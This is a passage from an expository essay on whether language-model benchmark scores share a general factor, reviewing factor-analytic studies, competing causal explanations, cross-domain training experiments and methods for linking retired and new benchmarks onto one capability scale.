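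The researchers chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which finds the point after which another factor improves the fit too little to justify the added complexity. It gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (31%) and language modelling, or predicting the next piece of ordinary text (17%). These percentages can't be compared with the 58%, because the researchers rotated the factors to line up with clusters of tasks, which divided the general variance among them.

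The three factors also correlate with one another. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlate at 0.22. A general factor above them would produce these correlations if comprehension loaded on it at about 1.0, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43. Finding three factors is therefore not evidence against a general factor, although the fit doesn't support one either because, as with three tests, there are only three correlations to fit.

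The study has a more serious weakness in its sample of 29 language models. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fits poorly (CFI = 0.70, RMSEA = 0.26). A Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups, but it used the same sample. Two of the language models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored more than three standard deviations above average on reasoning, and no other model scored much above one. Both come from the same OpenAI series, and together they account for nearly 80% of the variance in the reasoning scores. The "reasoning" factor may therefore largely describe how that series differed from the other models available at the time.

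### One general factor and a group factor

Ilić and Gignac had a far larger sample, 591 models from Hugging Face, and twelve tests. They expected four group factors modelled on human abilities: reasoning, quantitative knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. Scores on the tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, but the planned model failed because it gave two group factors negative residual variance. Negative variance is impossible, and it usually means the data can't support so many separate factors.

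They then explored the data. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model had a TLI of only 0.81. A two-factor model fitted little better and gave one test a loading above 1. They settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all twelve tests and a weaker group factor for knowledge and reading. They also allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what these factors explained. This model fitted well on most indices, with a CFI of 0.98, although its RMSEA was 0.089. Because they built it after seeing the correlations, its good fit is weaker evidence than the same fit would have been for the model they had planned.

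The general factor explains 66% of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. An earlier draft reported 85%. The formula gives at least 75% for a first component with these correlations, so much of the gap between 66% and what a simpler analysis would report comes from the method, because the bifactor model assigns some of the shared variance to the knowledge and reading group.

Ilić and Gignac report an omega hierarchical of 0.94 for language models, compared with the mid-to-high 0.80s for people. But their published correlations and loadings imply a value of no more than about 0.87 for an equally weighted total of standardised scores. They may have used a different weighting or version of the coefficient. Either value supports using a total score with these tests, but 0.87 would be no higher than the figure for people.

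The battery is also narrow. Nine of its twelve tests consist of questions from MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. The researchers note that the lack of variety, including the absence of spatial tests, probably inflated the general factor somewhat. They repeated the analysis with 1,599 and 2,415 models and found much the same structure, but those samples came from the same download and used the same tests.

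### One factor with leftovers

Federiakin examined two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard, each with six benchmarks. The older version had 3,792 models and included MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The newer version had 1,543 models at the time and includes MATH and MuSR.

On the older leaderboard, the standardised loadings range from 0.65 to nearly 1.00. The average of their squares is about 0.77, so the factor explains about 77% of the variance. The one-factor model still fits badly by most indices, with an RMSEA of 0.30, but its SRMR is 0.054, so the typical error is small. The invented battery showed the same combination.

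The largest error involves TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, which tests whether a language model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The general factor alone implies a correlation of about 0.61 between them, but the revised model estimates about 0.46. Federiakin suggests that a language model good at picking what sounds plausible may be more likely to repeat a popular falsehood. MMLU and GSM8K correlate more strongly than the factor implies, probably because both contain mathematics. Adjusting for these two pairs improved the fit, but the RMSEA was still 0.21, and a third adjustment produced another impossible negative variance.

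On the newer leaderboard, the factor explains less of the variance but the model fits better. After a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the loadings imply that the factor explains 54% of the variance, and the initial RMSEA is 0.09. A high percentage of variance explained doesn't show that the model fits well.

Federiakin reached a good fit by adding four leftover correlations one at a time, each time choosing the one expected to improve the fit most. Without the guessing correction, the same procedure added five. Only two pairs appear in both lists. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlates with MuSR more than expected, and MuSR correlates with instruction-following less than expected. These two correlations are more credible than the others, which depend on how the analyst treats guessing.

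Factor scores and a plain average put the same models at the top of the older leaderboard but ordered many in the middle differently. The uncertainty in the scores was often larger than the differences between models, so much of that reordering may not be meaningful.

### Newer benchmarks and simple cognitive tests

The 75% figure in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes from principal axis factoring, and parallel analysis supported a single factor. The loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions. They imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between the ten benchmarks, so the 75% figure is almost exactly that average expressed as a percentage.

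The researchers also built a benchmark called NeuroCognition from three tests that psychologists use with people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. In the spatial working memory test, they search boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly rechecking a box. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, they work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Ten recent models took text and image versions of the tests.

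Their overall NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks (the ten in the factor analysis plus a test of questions with images). With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so success on these simpler tasks probably does go along with general benchmark performance, but the relationship could be anywhere from moderate to very strong.

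The image version of Raven's matrices is an exception. It correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average, though the interval is again very wide, from about −0.57 to 0.68. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids. That could reflect a separate visual reasoning ability, but only six models had scores on both tests. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, strongly influences the result because it scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2, while none of the others reached 10%.

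A factor analysis of ten mostly text-based benchmarks could not have found a visual dimension, even if one exists. An ability can appear as a separate factor only if at least two benchmarks share it beyond what the general factor covers.

### More tasks and a hint of a second dimension

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) assembled a much broader battery called WILD, which contains the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding, medicine and business. They ran every model on every task with the same software, so no results are missing. They left out explicit reasoning models, which write out long workings before answering, because these cost more to run and have extra settings to choose.

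The first component explains almost 70% of the variance. With this many tasks, the share given by the formula nearly equals the average correlation, so the breadth of the tasks alone did not make the general component disappear. However, the models range from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems, and such a wide range of ability raises the correlations. In parallel analysis, up to three components were larger than those from random data. Krumdick and colleagues therefore used three dimensions in their method for predicting scores on new tasks, while keeping one general dimension active for every question.

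The extra components in that study have no names. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tries to interpret one from its own analysis, which uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, restricted to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second is borderline by parallel analysis, and the rest look like noise.

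Models that score high on the second component tend to do well on office tasks, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and less well on video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scores lowest of all. Epoch AI thinks the pattern matches Anthropic's apparent emphasis on agents that write code.

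The interpretation is plausible, but the method may have partly created the component. Because the table has many gaps, Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases. If similar models often come from the same developer, this step could exaggerate the differences between developers.

### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Battery | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
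| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Exploratory factors, Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, nine from MMLU | Bifactor model | General factor (66%) and one group factor |
| Federiakin | 3,792 and 1,543 | Six benchmarks each | One-factor confirmatory model | One factor (about 77% and 54%) with leftover correlations |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring, parallel analysis | One factor (75%) |
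| Krumdick and colleagues | 65, no reasoning models | 163 tasks | Principal components, parallel analysis | First component near 70%, up to three kept |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components, gaps filled by estimation | First component about 50%, second borderline |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the test batteries. HELM has several tasks that score a model purely on predicting text, and these form a separate factor. Later batteries mostly lack such tasks, so that factor can't appear in them. Epoch AI's data include video and computer use, which gives models more ways to differ. The first component explains about 50% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation just under 0.5. In a smaller set of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which would give a first component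 of about 75%. Epoch AI's data can therefore produce quite different figures, depending on which benchmarks the analyst includes and how they handle missing scores.

The model populations differ as well. Burnell's sample mixes models trained only to predict text with models further trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on language modelling, which makes those two factors more distinct. They would probably be less distinct if every model had been instruction-tuned. Pooling models from many years, by contrast, favours a single factor.

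The rules for deciding how many factors to keep matter even when the data are identical. Ilić and Gignac would have reported one factor if they had stopped at parallel analysis, but they added a group factor after checking the model's fit. Federiakin found similar correlations left unexplained by the general factor, but recorded them as correlations between pairs of benchmarks, arguing that extra factors need a theory behind them. Both analyses describe a strong general factor with some structure beneath it, much like the hierarchy in human abilities. The number of factors reported in each abstract depends on what the researchers chose to call a factor.

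### When a second factor matters

A single published score fails when a second factor changes which model is better for a purpose that users care about. The existence of a second factor, even one with strong statistical support, is not enough to invalidate the score.

The size of the second component is a poor guide to how often that happens. In the invented battery, the contrast between maths and reading accounts for only 14% of the variance. Suppose a user wants the better of two models for maths, and performance at maths depends on the general factor with a weight of 0.7 and the maths factor with a weight of 0.4. If both abilities follow a normal distribution and the two models are picked at random, the one with the higher general score is the worse choice about one time in six. If the user chooses only among similar models, whose general ability varies half as much, this rises to more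 than one time in four. The second factor therefore causes more wrong choices among leading models, because their general scores are similar.

Reversals of this kind do occur, and when they do, a single number can't rank the models correctly on both tasks. Among Burnell's models, GPT-NeoX scored higher than text-davinci-003 on language modelling (1.22 to 0.47) but far lower on reasoning (−0.30 to 3.58). In the NeuroCognition tests, the open model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of the image-based Raven's puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28%, a gap too large to be chance on 140 puzzles. But on the hard text version of the spatial memory test, GPT-5 had a perfect score and Qwen averaged 0.76.

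It is less clear whether Claudiness, the second component, causes such reversals. Its weights suggest that a buyer who needs an agent to operate a computer might choose a different model than a buyer who needs advanced mathematics. But the Claude models with the highest Claudiness scores date from 2024 and 2025, and several are older and generally weaker than GPT-5, so they are not necessarily better at computer use. A fairer test would compare models of similar general ability, released at about the same time, on computer tasks that were not used to define the component.

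## Explaining why benchmark scores correlate

A general factor shows that some language models do better than others across benchmarks, but several different causes would produce that pattern. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a statistical model with one common cause behind all the tests can imply exactly the same correlations as one with no common cause, in which abilities help one another grow. Further factor analysis can't distinguish between the two, but experiments can, because the two explanations predict different results when someone changes a test-taker.

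The reason benchmark scores correlate affects what a composite score is good for. If one ability produces all the scores, a language model that does well on familiar benchmarks should also do well on a new kind of task. If developers have built up each skill separately, a high score is much weaker evidence of how the model will do on tasks they haven't worked on.

### A single common cause

The simplest explanation is that one property of the test-taker contributes to every score. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) review candidates for this property in people, including mental energy and the brain's processing speed.

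In a language model, the common property might be how well the network picks up patterns from text. Improving it should raise every benchmark score, in proportion to the benchmark's loading. This explanation could still hold if training on one subject fails to help with others, because the training may not have improved the common property.

### Many overlapping abilities

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any common cause. In his theory, a mind has many independent elements, or "bonds", and each test draws on a sample of them. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, a test is equally likely to draw on any bond, and tests correlate because their samples overlap.

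Suppose that language models have 100 separate abilities, which vary independently from model to model and all by the same amount. Each test uses a random 60 of them, and a model's score is their sum. If each ability has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 60. Two tests share 60 × 0.6 = 36 abilities on average, and only the shared ones make the scores move together. The correlation is therefore

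36 / 60 = 0.6.

Most pairs of tests share between 31 and 41 abilities by chance, so most correlations fall between 0.52 and 0.68. An analyst would find a positive manifold and a general factor that explains about 60% of the variance, even though no general ability exists. The factor would still be a useful summary, because it corresponds to a model's total across all 100 abilities.

Spearman's product rule also holds, at least on average. Each test's loading is the square root of the proportion of abilities it uses, so a test that uses 81 of the 100 abilities has a loading of 0.9, and one that uses 49 has a loading of 0.7. The two tests share about 40 abilities and correlate at 0.63, the product of their loadings. A one-factor model can therefore fit very well even when the scores come from 100 unrelated abilities.

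This theory implies that broad tests should have high loadings. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly too, and that tests as similar as repeating digits forwards and backwards sometimes correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust these observations are.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is a newer version of the idea. It separates processes specific to one kind of task from executive processes, such as controlling attention, that many tasks require. In language models, the nearest equivalents of executive processes might be following instructions and keeping track of a long text. Improving either could raise scores in law, medicine and coding without adding any knowledge of those subjects.

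### Abilities that help one another

In the mutualism model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated as each helps the others grow. Language helps children reason, for example, and reasoning helps them learn language. In van der Maas and colleagues' equations, each ability settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. If ten abilities have unrelated limits and each gains 8% of the level of every other, any two of them correlate at about 0.58 when growth stops.

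Such weak links are enough, and some can even be negative. Gignac has objected that correlations should then be lower in young children, whereas the general factor is already stable from about age three. Two proponents of mutualism have disputed his premise. The question is easier to study in language models because developers can save copies of a model at many points during training. If practice with code helps with maths and vice versa, correlations across a set of models should strengthen as they train.

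### Model size

The general factor in language models may also have causes that don't apply to people, the most obvious being model size. Among 577 of the models that Ilić and Gignac studied, the number of parameters correlated with the general factor at 0.54, or 0.62 by rank. The 0.54 correlation means that a linear relation with size accounts for about 29% of the variance in the factor.

General factor scores improved less with size as models grew larger. They rose sharply from 100 million to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Scores on the weaker group factor for knowledge and reading stopped improving at around 15 to 20 billion. One likely reason is that larger models need more training text to make use of their size, but Ilić and Gignac had no data on the amount of text.

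Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much of the correlation between tests disappears after controlling for model size. Across 19 BBH subtasks, the average rank correlation was 0.64. Kearns fitted a curve predicting each subtask's scores from parameter count and correlated the residuals. The average fell to 0.48, roughly what one would expect if size accounted for 31% of the variance in every subtask. Size is therefore a substantial cause of the positive manifold, but most of the correlation remains after controlling for it.

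Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. In the simplest factor model of the BBH scores, one factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explain. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size and allows for the floor and ceiling of percentage scores, the largest factor's share falls to 41%. But a third model that allows for the floor and ceiling and leaves out size also gives 41%. The drop therefore seems to come from allowing for the floor and ceiling rather than from including size.

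Even a perfect correlation between benchmark scores and model size wouldn't show that models have a single ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, height, vocabulary and throwing distance all correlate because all three increase with age. Size could similarly improve many separate abilities at once.

### Observational scaling laws

Training compute is a better measure of scale than the number of parameters alone, because it also depends on the amount of training text. A common estimate of compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model processes in training. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this estimate to connect compute with the general dimension in benchmark scores.

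They collected 77 base models from 21 families, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The first principal component of the benchmark scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The researchers treated these components as capabilities and proposed two relations:

capability = family's efficiency × log(compute) + family's starting point

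logit(score on a new task) = weighted sum of capabilities + constant.

Within a model family, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability. Families differ in how much they gain, but all of them draw on the same few capabilities. Within each family, a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the first component. Comparing models within a family comes close to an experiment, since they differ mainly in scale. But most families have only three to five sizes, and a straight line easily fits so few points.

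With this method, Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only results from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

Later work supports the link between compute and the first component but suggests that compute's relationship to other abilities is more complicated. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that, as compute increased, the upper limit of performance rose clearly for the first component and stayed almost flat for the second and third. Ruan and colleagues had found that, within model families, the lesser components generally followed compute too. Both results could be right if extra compute moves different families in different directions on those components. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed hundreds of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard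 and found that separate patterns for different skills described their progress better than one overall law.

Kearns compared three ways of predicting the best models' scores on a BBH subtask not used to estimate their capabilities. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components as Ruan and colleagues do, and 1.16 using Kearns's own model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Scores on other subtasks clearly carry information about a model that its size does not, such as how well its developer trained it.

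### Shared text and developers' choices

Krakauer suggests that models' scores may correlate because developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text. The explanation also needs some difference in that text, such as its amount or quality, because text that every model has processed in the same way can't create differences between them. For instance, a developer that removes more junk from its web pages may raise its model's scores in history, chemistry and coding together.

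Krakauer tried to tell a shared mechanism from a statistical by-product by removing the first component and checking whether the remaining correlations between benchmarks kept the same sign in two periods. Four of six pairs did, all of them negative, which he takes as evidence of real trade-offs. These stable signs are weak evidence of anything about the models, because removing the first component makes most of the remaining correlations negative automatically. When the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, the remainders of a model's scores must add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark requires low ones elsewhere. With five benchmarks, the average correlation should be close to −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

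Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do everything. A well-funded company would then improve on every benchmark while a poorly funded one improved on few, and these differences in funding would produce a general factor.

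Epoch AI regards the "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though such data might also improve other skills. As a test, it proposes finding a benchmark of something unusual, which no developer has prepared for, and seeing whether scores on it follow the general dimension. However, it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its training data are secret.

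### Whether shared architecture matters

Some critics think that a general factor in people is no reason to expect one in AI. Nearly all humans have the same basic faculties, including vision, long-term memory and language, so they can attempt the same tests and differ mainly in how well those faculties work. AI systems can lack some faculties entirely. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was better than any human at Go but could not attempt a reading test, so it would make little sense to ask whether it was more intelligent than a language model.

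This is a good argument against a single scale for all AI systems, but it is weaker for language models. Nearly all of them are transformers that learn by predicting text. They can attempt the same written tests, and each model uses one network for all of them, so an improvement to that network can affect every subject. Researchers have also found general factors within several animal species, including dogs and orangutans. This too suggests that a general factor requires similarity within the population tested, but no particular resemblance to humans.

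The shared design lets differences in size, data or training affect many tasks, but it doesn't explain the correlations by itself, for the same reason that shared text doesn't. These differences affect fewer tasks when models have different tools. If some models in a sample can process images or search the web and others can't, scores on tests that depend on those tools may correlate less with scores on the other tests.

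Reddy (2025) makes a more sweeping claim in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*. Under the heading "The G-Factor Illusion", Reddy states as a theorem that the general factor in language models is a function of correlations in the training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to prompts, and side effects of splitting text into tokens. Reddy concludes that this factor has nothing in common with human g. But the paper doesn't prove the theorem or specify the function, so the formula makes no testable predictions. The study also doesn't extract a general factor from its data.

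The data don't support the conclusion either. Every model with results scored 100% on the knowledge questions when a program required an exact match, but only 25% to 62% when a second AI model judged the answers. Reddy calls this a statistical impossibility and blames the use of human categories. In the paper's example, a wordy but correct answer fails the exact match and passes the judge's check, which is the opposite of the reported pattern. A scoring error is a much more likely explanation. Reddy also calculates the probability of so many perfect scores as if the models had guessed each answer by tossing a coin.

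Reddy's four proposed causes could still be worth testing one at a time. For example, if sensitivity to prompts contributes to the general factor, rewording the questions separately for each benchmark should weaken the correlations.

### Intelligence or achievement

Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence, in people and machines, as a test-taker's maximum capacity to complete tasks that are new to it. Achievement is what someone can do after instruction or practice in a particular area. A law graduate who passes the bar examination demonstrates achievement, because candidates are expected to study for it, whereas studying the answers to an intelligence test would make the result invalid.

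Practice can greatly improve performance on one task without improving it on similar tasks. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students raised this to 68 and 82 after about 250 hours of practice, and one of them reached 106 after another 350 hours. But a later study found that training people to remember digits did not improve their memory for letters. Similarly, people who retake Raven's matrices get about two more of the 36 puzzles right each time, apparently because they become more familiar with the format rather than better at reasoning.

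Training AI systems on the kinds of problem used to test them raises the same doubt. According to one review of AI methods for matrix puzzles, the 60 puzzles in a standard human test were too few for training. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that there is stronger evidence for artificial achievement than for artificial intelligence. Partly for this reason, Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it measures achievement or intelligence.

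Correlations can't show that a general factor reflects intelligence, because a general factor of achievement would appear if some models simply had more training in every subject than others. Better evidence would come from tasks written after the models were trained, with rules that appear nowhere in their training data. If the general factor predicted scores on those tasks as well as it predicts scores on familiar ones, it would be hard to explain as the result of practice. But novelty is a matter of degree, and fewer tasks will be new to a model with broader training.

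Measuring how fast models learn would partly avoid this problem. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, allowing for what it already knows. Gignac and Szodorai consider this definition too narrow because learning is only one part of human intelligence. But an evaluator could still apply it by giving several models the same few worked examples of an invented task and measuring how much each improves. If the factor reflects intelligence in this sense, then among models that start at the same level, those with higher general scores should improve more.

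### Training on one subject and testing the others

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to train a model on one subject and see what happens to the rest.

| Explanation | Expected result of training on one subject | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Gains on every test in proportion to its loading, if the training reaches that ability | Different training methods that each help some subjects and harm others |
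| Overlapping abilities | Gains on tests that use the same abilities | Transfer that bears no relation to the overlap between tests |
| Abilities that help one another | Gains that spread further as training continues | No spread even after long training |
| Developers improving each skill separately | Gains in the trained subject only | Large gains in subjects outside the training |

Several groups have run versions of this experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of answer that succeed more likely. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tests of other subjects one model gained and the other lost. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding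 but did not raise all its other scores.

The researchers then compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after the maths training. The average number of different strategies it used per question, in up to 16 attempts, fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Cheng and colleagues argue that training strengthens strategies that work for maths and suppresses others, so the model gets better at tasks where the strengthened strategies also work and worse at tasks that need the suppressed ones. This resembles the overlap theory but adds that abilities can compete. It also explains how training on the same problems can affect two models differently, since each starts with its own preferred strategies.

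Other experiments with maths training have had mixed results too. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), maths training led to steady gains on maths tests from primary school to competition level, but very small gains in coding and science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), two smaller models maintained or slightly improved their scores on BBH and a coding test. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 published reasoning models that were strong at maths. The improvement carried over to other subjects in only some of them, though the models differed in many ways besides their maths training.

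Whether training on one subject helps with another also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on six subjects. Maths, code and science benefited from training on other subjects, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when models trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned much maths, code and science from their original training text, and that training on other subjects helped them use it.

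These results count against the strong version of Epoch AI's deep world, in which every successful improvement raises everything. They also count against a purely contingent world, because some skills improve without being trained directly. The results best fit overlapping abilities. But the experiments mostly use small models, and they involve a fairly short period of extra training after a model has learned most of what it knows. The general factor comes largely from differences in the amount and quality of models' original training. A cause acting during that original training could raise all scores together even if later maths practice does not.

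Gignac and Szodorai point out that researchers can experiment on AI systems in ways they can't on people, for example by varying a system's processing efficiency and observing how the correlations between its abilities change. With language models, researchers could train many small models from scratch, varying only the compute for some and only the mix of subjects in the training text for others. If extra compute raised all the scores in proportion to their loadings, whatever the mix, the result would favour a common cause. If removing code from the text also lowered maths scores, the result would suggest overlap or mutual help, and tests at several stages of training could show whether the effect grows as mutualism predicts. If each score depended only on how much text the model had on that subject, the general factor among commercial models would mostly reflect how evenly their developers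 had spread their effort.

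## Keeping one scale as benchmarks are retired

A published index has to remain usable after its benchmarks are retired. When the maintainer replaces a saturated benchmark with a harder one, new scores may not be comparable with those already published.

The simplest index, an average of the current tests, can't track progress when a test is replaced. Suppose an index averages four tests, and its maintainer replaces one on which a model scores 95% with one on which it scores 35%. The model's index score falls by 15 points, although the model hasn't changed.

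### An average that changes its tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is an average of this kind. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated and added two harder tests of professional work. The company had held back updates to keep the index stable through a run of major model launches. In version 5, released on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped three more tests, added two and upgraded another three. The index is now a weighted average of nine tests, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 others as "legacy" evaluations.

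Two days before the September change, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a score of 59. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in version 5, has 58. Google ranked only seventh among AI companies in the September version, so its higher earlier score doesn't show that its model was better than the best one available in October.

Some of the fall comes from how Artificial Analysis picked the new questions. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and the company left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61% on the remaining 40. If it can also solve the other 30, its score on all 70 would be about 78%.

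The gaps between models change too. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the best open-weight entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 12 points behind. It counts as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best model already available for download is 26 points behind.

The gap grew from 3 points to 12 partly because the scale stretched. The difference in score between the lowest and highest reasoning settings of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 in version 5, and for Claude Sonnet 5.5 it grew from 20 to 29. Stretching a 3-point gap in the same proportions would make it 4 to 6 points. The rest of the increase probably comes from what the new tests measure. Kimi has the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was in both versions, but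 it is about 30 points behind the best models on two of the tests added in version 5.

The gap may also have widened because tests with private questions or answers now carry 60% of the weight, up from 40% in September. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers, which is harder to do when tests are private. The 12-point gap may therefore be the more accurate one, but it isn't evidence that open-weight models lost ground in October.

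Version 5 also interrupted the index's historical record, because it re-scored only the newest models. For that reason the organisation Globaia, which had used the index to chart the AI race since 2023, switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November. Re-testing the older models would not have helped much. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried on its new science test scored under 10%, and models from 2023 would presumably all score near zero.

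Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 as a second number meant to stay consistent over time. The company estimates it with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, so that models released years apart are comparable. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, the index draws on the company's own evaluations and shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. The company also uses it to chart how the cost of reaching a given level of capability changes, which requires a fixed scale. Readers can't tell from the method's name how the index treats saturated scores or how far old values move when new tests are added. Epoch AI has published those details for a similar index.

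### Linking two tests through one model

Linking places scores from different benchmarks on one scale. It works the same way as item response theory, which can compare students who sat exams of different difficulty. The theory treats a result as depending on both the student's ability and the exam's difficulty, and estimates the two together. Linking relies on models that have taken both the old benchmark and the new one. Their old scores indicate how capable they are, which makes it possible to estimate the new benchmark's difficulty from their new scores.

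Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point, and it reflects how much a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope.

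To see how linking works, suppose two tests both have a slope of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 88% on the old test. The equation gives that score when C − D = 2, so A's capability is 2. A scores 27% on the new test, which corresponds to C − D = −1, so the new test has a difficulty of 3.

Model B came out later, and nobody has run it on the old test. It scores 73% on the new one, so its capability is 4, which is 1 unit above the test's difficulty. That makes B 2 units more capable than A. B and many other strong models would score about 98% on the old test, which is why it was no longer useful.

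B's position depends entirely on A's score on the new test. If A had scored 20% instead of 27%, the new test's difficulty would be about 3.4, and B and every later model linked through that test would move up by about 0.4. An error this large can easily happen by chance. If the new test had 40 questions and each model tried them once, a score of 27% would have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

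One shared model is also not enough to determine the new test's slope. A's score of 27% fits equally well with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3, a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5, or a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 4. B's capability would then be 4, 3 or 6, respectively.

A second shared model determines the slope if its capability differs from A's. Suppose its capability is 1. A score of 12% on the new test would imply a slope of about 1 and leave B at 4, while a score of 5% would imply a slope of about 2 and lower B to 3. On a 40-question test, those scores differ by about three questions, so reliable linking needs many shared models spread over a range of capability.

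### Fitting many benchmarks at once

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent set-up. Others came from outside sources whose testing conditions varied more. The researchers excluded any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. It also applies a small penalty to large values. Without this penalty, the best capability estimate for a model that scored 100% on everything would be infinite. The calculation uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any upward trend over time comes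 from the scores.

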